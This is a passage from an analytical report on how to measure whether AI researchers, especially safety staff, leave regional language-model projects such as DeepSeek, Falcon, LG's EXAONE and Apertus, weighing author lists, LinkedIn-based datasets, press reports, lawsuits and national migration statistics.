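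Labels can also change from one report to the next. According to Zegart and Johnston, DeepSeek's first paper listed 53 people in business, compliance, data annotation and design teams without making them authors. Seven of them were in compliance. The V2 report a few months later merged business and compliance into one category, and by R1 the company distinguished only between core contributors and everyone else, so an analyst following the compliance staff would lose track of them. Forty of the 53 became authors on later papers, and anyone who relied on author lists alone would take them for new hires.

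Author lists can differ even between copies of the same paper. Zegart and Johnston compared the first R1 report with the preprint server's entry for it and found nine people who appeared in only one of the two.

The asterisks for departed staff are the most useful addition because they identify people who left even if those people never publish again. In the January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, five of the 194 people (2.6%) have one, and none of the five is a core contributor. The Star's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026) concluded that the company had kept all 18 of its core scientists. At the time, this was the best available evidence on how well DeepSeek retained the people behind R1, but it doesn't show whether safety staff stayed.

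*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses asterisks to mark two of the 18 core group members as departed, so the company had lost at least 11% of the group by then. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, has new asterisks and no longer lists several people who had one in the V4 report. An analyst who checked only the newest report would miss those people, so it is important to save every version.

The number of asterisks can also fall. *Core Chinese research team behind cutting-edge AI model R1 remains intact* (2026), an anonymous repost of a press story, counts six in the first version of the R1 report, from January 2025. It counts ten in the version published in *Nature* that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and five in the version of January 2026. The story treats this as a sign that the company held on to its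 people. People who leave normally stay away, so the drop from ten to five must mean that some came back, that the company corrected mistakes, or that it removed names. It did remove some, since at least one person in the first PDF is missing from the January 2026 list. It's hard to draw any conclusion from the drop without knowing which explanation is right.

DeepSeek may also have missed some departures. According to the directory labindex.pages.dev, one of the company's co-founders left in early 2025, but his name has no asterisk in the January 2026 list. The directory is a minor site and could be wrong, but if it is right, the true number of departures is higher than five.

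*Sona Technical Report* (Udeneev, Krasilnikov and colleagues, 2026) also marks contributors who have left the team, 8 of 34, or 24%. That share is about nine times DeepSeek's, but people may not be leaving nine times as fast, because neither list gives dates and the Sona contributors may have had longer to leave. The lists also don't distinguish a resignation from the end of an internship. With a joining date and a leaving date for each person, an analyst could calculate departures per person-year. A regional project that already publishes a contributions statement, as Apertus does, could add both dates with very little work.

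An asterisk doesn't show where someone went, either. The next employer's model report occasionally does, as with an LG researcher who is listed in the reports of two rival models.

### Three safety papers to try

Safety papers from regional projects avoid one difficulty with model reports, because everyone on the author list has at least some connection to safety work. Three papers would make a reasonable first trial. *Do-Not-Answer*, from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, presents requests that a model ought to refuse. *SQuARe*, from the Korean internet company Naver, collects sensitive questions with acceptable answers. *AnswerCarefully*, from the Japanese group LLM-jp, contains examples of safe answers in Japanese.

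The trial would compare each author's affiliation on the original paper with those on the same person's papers from 2025 and 2026. This requires searching for every author by hand. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so there are no counts to report, including the number of people who can't be traced. Even a complete trial would only be an illustration, because three papers don't represent all regional projects.

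A study would also need to report results separately for each paper. *Do-Not-Answer* and *SQuARe* came out in 2023, so their authors have had about three years to move. *AnswerCarefully* came out in 2025, and new affiliations take time to appear in print, so many moves would not show up yet. Some of the MBZUAI authors may have been students who were due to leave anyway. A Naver researcher who moved to a company that publishes less might disappear from the data, while one who moved to a university would be easy to find.

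Affiliations are also harder to interpret for LLM-jp, because its members come from many universities and companies and generally sign papers with the name of their own institution. A professor could stop working on the Japanese model and list the same affiliation on her next paper. Her unchanged affiliation would be evidence of national retention but not of project retention. The same goes for the staff of EPFL and ETH Zurich who work on Apertus. To find out whether they are still on the project, an analyst would have to check the next model report for their names or ask them.

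## What can professional profiles show?

A researcher who joins a company and stops publishing no longer appears in author lists, but she will often add the new job to LinkedIn. Her profile may list every employer, job title, location and date, and so show a move to a bank or startup that no paper would reveal. Data companies copy these profiles and sell them as career histories. One such company, Revelio Labs, has more than 1.1 billion profiles, according to *Revelio Labs*, a catalogue entry from WRDS, the Wharton School's data service. Two large studies published in 2026 use its data, but they cover AI workers in general and don't identify safety researchers separately.

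### How a profile becomes data

Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), which covers the company's American job statistics, gives the fullest account of the first step. Data providers copy each public profile only from time to time. Software then removes accounts that look fake, for instance because the name contains numbers or the owner changes jobs too often. It also combines duplicate profiles when the names, education and work histories are similar enough.

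The next step is to match employers, because people write the same name in different ways, such as "Bank of America" and "BofA". Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* explains that the company gives all such variants one identifier and, by default, counts subsidiaries under their parent company. This grouping also applies to years before an acquisition. For example, Revelio Labs' *FAQs* says that staff of the grocery chain Whole Foods count as Amazon employees from 2008, although Amazon only bought the chain in 2017.

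If Revelio Labs treats Aleph Alpha as a Cohere subsidiary once their merger closes, its data won't show the merger as a mass departure. But a researcher who left Aleph Alpha for Cohere in 2024 would then seem never to have changed employer. Similarly, someone who left LG AI Research for another LG company could appear to have stayed. Revelio Labs can separate subsidiaries on request, and anyone studying model teams would need to ask for that.

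The company classifies jobs by grouping titles that involve similar activities, and can reduce about 17,000 roles to 10 broad categories. If a title is vague, its models predict the occupation from the person's skills, earlier titles and connections, so they may classify a "manager" who used to write software as a technical manager. This is sensible for workforce statistics, but it could hide a change of topic. Frontier labs often use the title "member of technical staff", which doesn't indicate what someone works on. If a former SEA-LION safety tester has that title, the models may classify her partly by her old job, and the data would then show her still in safety with no evidence about her new work.

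Profiles show when someone moved through the start and end dates that people enter themselves, often late. Revelio Labs compares old snapshots of a company's workforce with newer ones to see how many moves people reported late, then uses that pattern to estimate how many recent moves are still missing. This improves the totals but doesn't identify who has left.

Finally, Revelio Labs weights the data, because some groups use the sites less than others. If 90% of American engineers have a profile, each profile counts as 1.1 people. If 25% of German nurses have one, each counts as four. The company uses detailed American statistics to work out how coverage differs between occupations, then extrapolates to other countries, assuming that occupation and country affect coverage independently. So if engineers in the United States are three times as likely as nurses to have a profile, the method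 applies the same ratio to South Korea.

All this seems to work fairly well for large totals. Monthly changes in the company's estimate of American employment closely follow those in the official payroll survey. The 2025 document gives the correlation as 0.74 in one place and 0.80 in another. But weights don't help in a cohort of 40 people, because counting one visible researcher as two and a half people doesn't show where the missing researchers went.

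The American statistics exclude interns, freelancers, the self-employed, full-time students and anyone at an employer with fewer than five observed profiles. In a small regional model project, these rules could exclude doctoral students on the team and would miss most people who left to found a startup.

### The interface brief on AI workers

Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni (2026) compared Revelio Labs' data from April 2024 and September 2025 in *Talent in, Talent out*, a study for interface, a technology think tank in Berlin. The later snapshot covered about 616 million people, 1.6 million of whom they classed as AI workers. They included 84 countries, each with at least 1,000 AI workers in the data.

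Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, sorted the AI workers into three tiers that interface had introduced a year earlier in *Technical Tiers* (2025). Tier 0 covers people in non-technical jobs in the AI industry and people interested in AI who work in another field. Tier 1 covers software developers and data scientists. Tier 2 covers people who develop, apply or research deep learning, the method behind modern language models. The team applied the tiers only to the 29 countries with large enough samples. Someone who does safety work on a regional model would probably be in tier 2, or in tier 1 if her profile mentioned only data filtering.

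The model put 80 of 100 hand-checked profiles in the right tier. With a test that small, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, and the brief gives no separate figure for each tier. The total of 1.6 million also depends heavily on what counts as AI work, and would be noticeably smaller without tier 0. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the definition of an "AI job" meaningfully affects any estimate of the workforce.

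By September 2025, Germany had more than 17,000 people in tier 2. Science|Business' *More tech workers are now moving from the US to Europe* reports that this was 65% more than the year before. The Netherlands gained 87% and Italy 117%, while France lost 45%. The article adds that some of these swings may be due to the method.

The German figures show how that could happen. A 65% rise to 17,000 is an increase of about 6,700 people. Germany also had more than 75,000 people in tier 1, so if the model had wrongly put 9% of them in tier 2 in the second snapshot and none in the first, that would account for the whole increase. Such a one-sided error is unlikely, but Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the model may classify a profile near a boundary differently on a second attempt. People also rewrite their profiles, and a German programmer who rewrote her job description around neural networks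 could move up a tier without changing jobs. In the United Arab Emirates, the number of LinkedIn members adding AI skills grew 80-fold between 2016 and 2025, and many of them had presumably not changed jobs.

It's hard to believe that France lost almost half of its AI researchers and engineers in the seventeen months between the snapshots. Pal and colleagues point to immigration data, in which long-term talent visas fell by 7.9% in 2025 and those for salaried workers by 15.9%. But those figures cover only new arrivals, and a moderate fall in arrivals can't explain the loss of half the people already there. Co-author Catherine Schneider also told Science|Business that French companies are hiring less and that some startups may have left for the United States. There may well have been a real decline that looked much larger because of changes in classification or coverage.

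A rise in the share of AI workers who took their degree in the country where they work does not by itself show that the country is getting better at keeping talent. The share rose from 46% to 49.8% in Germany, from 32.7% to 35.8% in Switzerland and from 50.2% to 59.1% in Finland, and in their brief Pal and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better retention. They may be right, but the share also rises when foreign-trained workers leave. If a country has 100 AI workers, 46 of them trained there, and eight of the foreign-trained workers leave, the domestic share rises to 46 out of 92, or 50%, even though the country has only lost people. Pal and colleagues themselves interpret a similar rise in France as part of its struggle to attract foreigners. Measuring retention would require following the same people from one snapshot to the next.

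The country of the degree also stands in for the country of origin. This is mostly reasonable, since only about 8% of bachelor's students in OECD countries come from abroad, but the share is 18% in the United Kingdom and up to 28% in Australia and New Zealand. A team that recruits internationally may have more exceptions than average. An Indian student who took her first degree at EPFL and stayed to work on Apertus would count as Swiss-trained. If she later went home, the data would show a Swiss-trained worker leaving for India.

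**Between the United States and Europe.** According to the brief, more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way. But the underlying analysis, Revelio Labs' *From Silicon Valley to the Seine* (2026), covers tech workers of all kinds. It found that migration had slowed both ways since 2023 and that the balance had slightly reversed. Science|Business attributes the change to a particularly steep fall in moves to the United States and describes Europe's lead as very small.

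Europe can therefore gain more tech workers than it loses, even if fewer move there than before. With invented numbers, if moves to the United States fell from 100 to 60 and moves to Europe fell from 80 to 62, Europe's net loss of 20 people would become a net gain of two. The fall in departures would itself help a European model project. But the data cover tech workers in general, and a frontier lab that badly wanted a particular safety researcher might still hire her in a slow year. The Revelio Labs article also lists France as the largest net destination for American tech workers, which seems at odds with the 45% fall. Both could be true, since the first figure covers a flow of tech workers and the second a count of AI specialists.

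The brief also reports that, among US workers who changed jobs, the share who took a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. This doesn't mean that 6% of all American workers left. The figure also includes people who work remotely from abroad for an American company, as CBS News explains, so a US employer still benefits from their skills.

### Moves between firms, 2010 to 2022

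The interface brief counts people at two dates, while *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) follows moves from one employer to the next. The study started with about 535 million Revelio Labs employment records from 58 countries and treated a job as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one of 213 terms. The list is broad and includes "semiconductor", "virtual reality" and "logistic regression" as well as "deep learning". None of the terms is specific to safety, so the study counts an "AI safety researcher" the same way as any other AI worker.

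For each year and region, they drew a network in which every move links the old firm to the new one. AI hiring became more concentrated. Among firms that took in at least one AI worker, the top tenth received 73.0% of AI arrivals in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. The equivalent share for other workers stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring.

The firms at the centre of the network changed often. Li and colleagues ranked firms with PageRank, which gives high scores to firms that hire from other high-scoring firms, and called the top tenth the core. On average, 72.6% of the core firms in the American network were still in the core a year later, compared with 66.9% in Europe and only 32.0% in Southeast Asia. In the networks for other workers, the figures were 90.5%, 91.0% and 79.8%, respectively.

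The measure that Li and colleagues call "retention" describes firms, not workers, so it does not show that Southeast Asian companies lose two thirds of their AI staff every year. A company can fall out of the core without losing any employees if its competitors hire more. The Southeast Asian sample is also very small. Only eight firms there received any AI workers in 2010, so in the early years one or two firms could change the result substantially.

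The study can't show where safety researchers from regional model projects go. It includes only moves between firms headquartered in the same market, either the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia. A move from a Singaporean company to Google therefore doesn't appear, even if the researcher joined Google's office in Singapore. South Korea and the UAE are outside all three markets. The networks also include only publicly listed companies, which excludes EPFL, ETH Zurich and AI Singapore, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed at the time.

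Li and colleagues also label each move by the job the person left. A move from an AI team to managing a bank branch counts as an AI move, but a software tester's move into safety research doesn't count unless her old job matched one of the terms. This is a reasonable way to trace where people take their experience, but it doesn't show whether they stay in the field.

The timing alone would rule the study out. Its networks end in 2022, before the first large Falcon model, the first SEA-LION models and Apertus. Li and colleagues had records up to 2024 but stopped earlier because the data on job changes got worse after 2022. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to study regional projects in the same way, because most of the relevant moves would have happened in those later years.

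### Finding a rare group in a large dataset

An analyst with this kind of data might try using a language model, as interface did for its tiers, to find the safety researchers, but this is difficult because there are so few of them.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 AI researchers do safety work, and that a classifier is right 80% of the time both for them and for everyone else. These inputs are assumed, since nobody knows the real share, and interface measured its 80% on a different task. The classifier would correctly flag 400 of the 500 safety researchers, but it would also flag 1,900 (20%) of the other 9,500. Only 400 of the 2,300 people flagged, or 17%, would do safety work.

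A better classifier helps, but it has to be very good before the list is usable.

| Accuracy for both groups | People flagged | Of whom safety researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,300 | 400 | 17% |
| 90% | 1,400 | 450 | 32% |
| 95% | 950 | 475 | 50% |
| 99% | 590 | 495 | 84% |

The wrong names also distort any rate calculated from the list. Suppose that 30% of the real safety researchers moved to frontier labs and 10% of the others did. Among the 2,300 flagged people, 120 safety researchers and 190 others would have moved, which is 13.5%. Safety researchers would then seem only slightly more likely than their colleagues to join a frontier lab, when in this example they are three times as likely.

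A funded study could check all 2,300 profiles by hand, which would take about 190 hours at five minutes each. This would remove the 1,900 wrong names but not recover the 100 safety researchers the classifier missed. Those 100 are unlikely to be a random sample, because a classifier is most likely to miss people who write little about their work, and staff at secretive companies may write the least.

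For a regional project, it makes more sense to start with a list of named safety researchers and look up each person's profile than to use a classifier to find them. The analyst still has to check whether they do safety work in their new jobs.

### Countries where fewer people have profiles

LinkedIn is much less common in some countries than in others. NapoleonCat's *Linkedin users in Republic of Korea* (2026) gives 5.8 million users in April 2026, or 11% of the population. NapoleonCat's *Linkedin users in Japan* (2026) gives 6.2 million in June, or 5%. Revelio Labs' American sample covers about 65% of the workforce. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Korean and Japanese ones are shares of the whole population, including children and pensioners. But even if only half of the population works and every user has a job, LinkedIn would cover only about 22% of workers in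 South Korea and 10% in Japan.

These counts are rough. NapoleonCat, a social media analytics company, takes them from the platforms' advertising tools. Its count of LinkedIn users in South Korea rose from 957,000 in January 2023 to 3.7 million in April. The number of users is very unlikely to have almost quadrupled in three months, so LinkedIn or NapoleonCat probably changed how it counted.

The user figures also cover everyone, and AI researchers are probably more likely than most people to have a profile. Half of the Korean users are between 25 and 34, and many people on model teams are likely to be in that age range. The Bank of Korea has used profile data to study the country's AI workers, so the coverage is evidently good enough for some purposes.

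The bigger danger is that people who go abroad, or hope to, have more reason to keep a profile than people who stay. Suppose 10 of 40 Korean safety researchers move abroad, and 90% of those who move have a current profile, compared with 40% of those who stay. The analyst finds nine of the people abroad and 12 of those at home, so 43% appear to have left when the true figure is 25%. Weights could correct this if someone knew what share of Korean AI researchers in each group had a current profile, but a general weight for the Korean workforce would not be precise enough.

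Comparisons between countries have the same problem. *LinkedIn data*, a methods note on the OECD's AI site, advises caution with figures on the concentration of AI talent, because they may depend on how many people in a country use LinkedIn. Pal and colleagues add that countries with stronger data protection norms may have fewer public profiles. If so, German or Swiss teams would be harder to follow than American ones, even if the same share of people were online.

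China is the extreme case, and Pal and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because Revelio Labs covers it so poorly. They still report that the share of AI workers with a Chinese degree fell from 15.3% to 10.8% in Singapore and from 10.6% to 7.7% in the United States, and they connect this with people returning to China. Such returns do happen, but the dataset can't show them, because a researcher who goes back to Beijing and stops using LinkedIn disappears from it. The share would also fall if other groups grew faster. In the United States, the share of AI workers with an Indian degree rose from 15.6% to 19.0% over the same period.

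### Late and vague updates

Some people don't update their profiles for months after changing jobs, especially after a layoff. Profiles therefore tend to make leavers look as if they had stayed, whereas leavers tend to disappear from author lists. If 14 of 40 people have left a project and four of them haven't updated their profiles, retention appears to be 75% instead of 65%. The error is largest for the most recent moves. An analyst who checks profiles two years after the starting date should therefore get a more accurate result by checking again six months later who was still there at the two-year mark.

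Other people update promptly but reveal little. A founder or early employee who doesn't want to name the company may write "stealth startup". This shows that she has left the project and roughly when, but the company could be working on safety tests or on shopping recommendations. Software that matches employers by name might also treat many unrelated stealth startups as one company. An analyst tracking a cohort should count her as a departure with an unknown destination. The analyst should include her when calculating project retention, and national retention if her profile gives a location, but leave her out when calculating how many people at startups do safety work.

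An analyst can check the profiles of 40 people by hand, where privacy law and the sites' terms allow it. It helps to record the date of each visit and compare the profile with the project's newest model report. An old entry for the project with no end date is weak evidence that someone still works there, because they may not have updated their profile. A new employer with a start date is much stronger evidence of a move, because the person had to update the profile to add it.

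## Which moves have been announced or reported?

Some researchers' moves become public because someone announces them or objects to them. A startup may introduce its founders, an institute may add a name to its staff page, a journalist may report a resignation, or a former employer may sue. These sources usually name the new employer and give at least a rough date. Unlike author lists and profiles, they sometimes also give a reason for the move, such as the pay.

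Most departures are never announced or reported, and those that are tend to involve senior people, founders or disputes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at Cohere, had raised $50 million for a startup called Adaption Labs with Sudip Roy, Cohere's former director of inference computing. Investors and customers want to know who runs a new company, but a newspaper would have little reason to report the resignation of someone who labelled data at Cohere.

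Court cases are even rarer, because an employer sues only when it considers a departure worth the legal cost and bad publicity. Both sides then disclose details that would normally stay private, but each selects the ones that help its case.

Reports like these can show that a particular move happened but can't give a departure rate, because ten articles about people leaving could be about a team of 20 or 500.

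### The Falcon builders who founded Adaptive ML

The clearest example of a move to a startup comes from the United Arab Emirates. On 11 March 2024, Kahn reported in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup with $20 million* that Julien Launay, Daniel Hesslow and Baptiste Pannier had founded Adaptive, later known as Adaptive ML. The Paris-based company had nine employees and was expanding in Paris and New York. It sold businesses tools for adjusting language models with feedback from their own staff and customers. Similar methods can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but Adaptive offered its tools as a way to make models more useful to businesses.

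According to Kahn's article in Fortune, Launay and Hesslow first worked at an AI hardware startup in Paris, then joined Pannier on the team that built Falcon at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. All three moved to Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, before starting Adaptive.

It is less clear that they ever left the institute, because they may not have been on its payroll. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023), which described Falcon's training data in June 2023, lists five of its nine authors, including all three founders, under the French company LightOn, and only the other four under TII. Five months later, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) listed all 14 of its authors under TII.

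An earlier agreement may explain the difference. In December 2021, TII (2021) announced that it would build a computing platform for large models with LightOn, so the founders could have worked on Falcon as LightOn employees. Launay's speaker biography for the Slush technology conference, *Julien Launay*, lists LightOn and Hugging Face as his earlier employers but not TII. The online directory AI Engineer also describes Adaptive's founders as former LightOn and Hugging Face staff, but it is a weak source and may have copied their own description.

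All three stopped working on Falcon, so where they were based while doing so makes little difference to a measure of project retention. It could determine the result for national retention, because if they did their Falcon work in Paris, the UAE lost access to their skills but no residents. An analyst using only the November 2023 paper would record three people moving from Abu Dhabi to Paris, while one using only the June paper would record no change of country.

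The headline on Kahn's article refers to the "team behind" Falcon, but the three founders were only 3 of the 14 authors on the November paper. However, the three of them, Launay, Hesslow and Pannier, are the only people the paper's contributions list names under pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from its main body of text. Launay was also one of three people listed under leadership. Their departure therefore took away 21% of the paper's authors, but arguably all of the team's pretraining experience.

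None of the three founders counts as a safety researcher under the rule that a public record must credit a named person with a specific safety task. The contributions list has no safety heading, and Almazrouei and colleagues left alignment to future work. The work closest to safety was cleaning the training data, which included blocking adult websites and checking the text for toxicity. The list credits five people with web data, and none of the founders is among them.

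One of those five, Alessandro Cappelli, appears in AI Engineer's list of Adaptive's six-person founding team. "Web data" is too vague to qualify him for a strict list of safety researchers, but he would be on a broader one. Kahn's article doesn't mention him, so he was easier to miss than the chief executive, even though his job came closest to safety.

On 30 June 2026, Datadog (2026), an American company that sells software for monitoring computer systems, announced that it had bought the startup Adaptive ML and would add it to its research lab. The lab's plans include training AI agents to help with monitoring. Datadog quotes Launay as Adaptive's co-founder and chief executive but doesn't give him a new title, and it doesn't mention his co-founders, Hesslow and Pannier. The founders' current jobs would need separate confirmation.

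TII has meanwhile continued the Falcon project under other people. NVIDIA's undated biography *Jingwei Zuo* describes him as a principal researcher at TII who leads its Falcon Foundational Models team. It credits him and his colleagues with several later models, including Falcon-H1. The November 2023 paper does not list Zuo among its 14 authors, so TII seems to have found a new leader from outside that group.

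### Korea's national contest as a reason to move

In South Korea, the government supports several teams at once and eliminates some after each evaluation. The first round ended on 15 January 2026. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that five teams had competed and that LG AI Research came first with 90.2 out of 100, against an average of 79.7. The science ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced.

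A contest like this could lead researchers at an eliminated company to leave because they want to keep working on a national model. The remaining companies might also try to hire from one another, because they need similar skills and have public money to spend on their models.

There is little public evidence of the first effect. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports that Naver Cloud and NC AI both declined to compete for an extra place in the second round. Many companies thought taking part would tie up staff they could use better elsewhere. That suggests the eliminated firms had other plans for their researchers, who may have moved to a different project within the same company. Newspapers would not report such a move, and an analyst should record it as "project ended".

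The evidence for the second effect is somewhat better. The contest's rules require teams to train their models from scratch, and the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for using existing open video and audio components without retraining them that way. Few people have been through a full training run, so anyone who has done one at a rival is an attractive recruit. *LG AI연구원, 엑사원·피지컬 AI 전문가 임원 발탁…인재 확보전 대응* (장, 2026), a November ZDNet Korea article on promotions at LG, reported that LG had asked researchers at some other companies whether they would join its EXAONE team. This reportedly happened after the second round, which LG, SK Telecom and Upstage all survived in August. The article doesn't identify the companies or indicate whether anyone accepted.

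The contest probably does less to make safety researchers valuable. One set of government tests, worth 10 of the 100 points, covered safety, mathematics, reasoning, long texts and reliability. If the five subjects counted equally, safety was worth two points. A company trying to climb the ranking would have had a stronger reason to hire someone who could improve its model's general performance.

### From LG to Upstage

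The best-documented move between two teams in the contest was in April 2026, during the second round, when an employee of LG AI Research joined Upstage. LG asked a court to stop him. Kim Hyun-ah described the dispute in two articles for the Korean business newspaper Edaily on 28 August.

He worked on post-training, in which developers adjust a trained model to follow instructions and behave as they want. This can include teaching it to refuse harmful requests, but neither article describes him as a safety researcher or credits him with a safety task, so he would not qualify for a strict cohort of safety researchers. His case still shows what can make someone leave a regional model team and how a former employer may respond.

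*Why Is LG Corp. Trying to Prevent Junior AI Researchers from Leaving?* (Kim, 2026) reports LG's account. LG said it had paid the researcher a retention bonus reserved for the top 5% of its core researchers. When he resigned, it offered to raise his base salary by 15% and pay him a further 20 million won a year for three years. LG also said it understood that Upstage had offered him stock options worth a total of 800 million won (a little over half a million US dollars) if he joined by 30 April.

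Upstage disputed that it had lured him away. A company official told Kim that the man had applied through open recruitment and was paid the same as other second-year employees. Both accounts of the pay could be true if Upstage gives large option grants to all such employees. Neither article includes the contract or a statement from him, so his reasons for leaving are unknown.

Even if LG's figures are right, the two offers are hard to compare. On an assumed salary of 100 million won, LG's offer would have added 35 million won a year, or 105 million over three years. Upstage's options look far more generous, but they could be worth much less than 800 million won if its share price is lower than expected. LG's offer would also have been low by industry standards. An insider quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *In Pangyo Cafes, Headhunters Are Handing Out Business Cards* said that developers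 who change jobs get at least 1.5 times their previous salary, usually with stock options.

**What the court decided.** LG argued that he had learned how it built its contest model, K-EXAONE 2.0, including how it chose the data and which experiments had failed. Upstage replied that he was a junior developer working on a different part of post-training. Kim (2026), in *LG Corp. Faces a Series of "Non-Compete" Lawsuits*, reports that the court dismissed LG's request in full because LG had not provided enough evidence that its trade secrets were threatened.

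It's unclear what happened next. One of the two articles reported that LG was preparing an appeal, and the other, published two minutes later, reported that LG was filing one. On 19 November, 장 mentioned only the original dismissal. No ruling on an appeal seems to have become public by early December 2026.

Despite this decision, a Korean court could still stop an AI researcher from joining a competitor. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Going to SK hynix?*, a court barred Samsung chip designers from joining its rival SK hynix for 18 months in July 2026, citing the need to protect technology of national importance. LG lost because its evidence was weak, so a company with better evidence about a language model might win.

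LG told Kim that it had never stopped ordinary researchers from leaving and that this was an exceptional case. If so, other people have left LG without being sued, and their departures can't be counted from court records. Disputes can also end before they reach a judge. In 2023, Naver sent a formal letter to an AI expert who had moved to SK Telecom, but the dispute did not become a full lawsuit.

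His departure probably did little harm to LG's model. An AI expert told Kim that it made no sense to claim one person's exit had affected the project, and LG passed the second round without him. Practitioners such as Lu and colleagues warn that losing a lead architect can delay a project by months, but he was a junior employee.

Both companies list him as a contributor in the technical reports on their second-round models. An analyst could look for such overlaps to detect similar moves without waiting for a lawsuit, although doing so also makes individuals easier to identify. A double listing doesn't show exactly when or why someone moved. In his case, the month and some of the financial details came from the court case.

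### An executive and a developer

LG also went to court over a former executive who had moved to the telecoms company KT. Early press reports got his destination wrong. They named him as head of a KT technology institute, but Kim found that he had taken a post at KT Estate, the group's property company, where he manages the use of AI in real estate. LG suspects that KT chose the post to get around his non-compete agreement. KT says that he went through an open hiring process and that there is no legal problem. The case was still before the first court in August.

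If his job title is accurate, he has gone from a company with a national model project to one that applies AI in a single industry, but his work could be much closer to what he did before if LG's suspicion is right. An analyst couldn't tell which is true from a title alone, whether it appeared in a newspaper or on LinkedIn. Former employees who fear a lawsuit also have a reason to describe their new work vaguely.

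The evidence is much weaker for a reported move from Kakao, a Korean internet company. In July 2025, The Asia Business Daily wrote in its article on headhunters that a core developer had recently joined a language-model subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank. The developer had been a key contributor to Kanana, Kakao's AI service, and the departure reportedly shocked people at the company. The article doesn't name the developer or the source of the story, give an exact date, or describe the developer as working on safety.

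Kakao later failed to win one of the five original places in the national contest, so it is debatable whether Kanana counts as a regional model project. If Kanana and SoftBank's models both count, the developer moved from one country's project to another's. Such a move is easy to overlook in a debate about American frontier labs. The same article quotes a Naver Cloud representative as saying that many interns leave after about a year for Silicon Valley or large Japanese companies.

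The table applies the earlier rules for recording moves to these cases.

| Who moved | Destination | Country | Recorded safety task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three founders from the Falcon team | Hugging Face, then Adaptive ML | Unclear where they lived while working on Falcon | None |
| LG post-training developer | Upstage | Same | None |
| Former LG executive | KT Estate | Same | None |
| Kakao developer | SoftBank subsidiary | Possibly changed to Japan | None |

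A strict cohort of safety researchers would include none of these six people, and there is no firm evidence that any of them moved to another country. The two LG cases became public through lawsuits, and a Korean company can probably sue more easily over a move to a Korean rival than over a move to California. Court cases are therefore likely to overstate the share of domestic moves, so these two don't show that Korean researchers mostly stay in Korea.

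### Safety institutes and frontier labs

The announcements, press reports and papers on the Emirati and Korean teams contain no confirmed moves by safety researchers from regional projects to national safety institutes or frontier labs. This is limited evidence, because those sources cover only two countries and mostly concern companies, and a move to an institute would be more likely to appear on its staff page. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of institute staff pages in the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan and South Korea with the contributor lists of regional models.

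Safety researchers could easily be making such moves without the press reporting any of them. If ten had moved and each move had a one-in-20 chance of being reported, there would be about a 60% chance that none was.

A better search would start with a list of each project's safety researchers. An analyst could look for each name on the institutes' staff pages, in the frontier labs' announcements and model reports, and on the person's own website. Any archived copies of the staff pages would help date arrivals and identify people who have since left.

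Looking up where everyone on an institute's staff page worked before is quicker than tracing researchers from each project, but it doesn't show what share of a project's safety researchers joined the institute. Suppose three of an institute's 50 listed staff, or 6%, came from regional model projects. Those three could be most of one project's safety researchers or a small fraction of several teams, and the staff page alone isn't enough to tell which.

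Staff pages are also incomplete. An institute may list only its managers, or leave out people who prefer not to appear. Some institutes belong to a larger organisation, so an employee's papers may show only the parent's name. Korea's institute, for example, opened in 2024 as part of ETRI, a state research institute with many other departments.

Frontier labs tend to announce executive hires and acquisitions, so they are unlikely to announce hiring someone who writes safety tests in Khmer. Her own website might be the only public source. But people choose what to include in their biographies and may leave out the project an analyst is looking for. For example, a search for "Technology Innovation Institute" would miss Launay's conference biography, although he helped lead the team that built Falcon.

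The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, has tried to compile a broader record and counts 105 moves among AI safety organisations. It shows that volunteers or a small team can collect many cases from public sources. But the tally depends heavily on a few well-known organisations, and the site warns that its data may be out of date. A researcher who left SEA-LION for Singapore's safety institute could be missing because nobody had added either employer. Calculating a departure rate would also require a count of the people who stayed.

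## Are AI researchers leaving the countries that build these models?

Unlike news reports and lawsuits, national statistics cover enough people to give migration rates. The published ones count everyone with AI skills, everyone who has produced AI research, or all highly skilled workers. None separates out safety researchers or the staff of a model project, so they can describe only the labour market in which a regional project hires.

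By these measures, South Korea and India lose more AI workers to other countries than they gain, while the United Arab Emirates gains more than it loses. Singapore has a net gain in some sources and a net loss in others.

### South Korea: 57,000 at home, 11,000 abroad

The most detailed figures come from *Labor Market and Job Mobility of AI Professionals* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Bank of Korea. They used Revelio Labs' profile data on about 1.1 million people who had worked in Korea between 2010 and 2024, and counted anyone with at least one AI skill as an AI worker. Under this broad definition, a hospital analyst who lists machine learning counts the same as someone who trains LG's EXAONE models.

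Korea had an estimated 57,000 or so AI workers in 2024. About 11,000 more were working abroad, including about 6,300 in the United States, according to ZUM News. The Korea Times (2025) puts those abroad at 16% of Korea's AI workforce, about 6 percentage points more than in other fields. That workforce must include the people abroad, because 11,000 is 16% of the combined 68,000 but 19% of 57,000.

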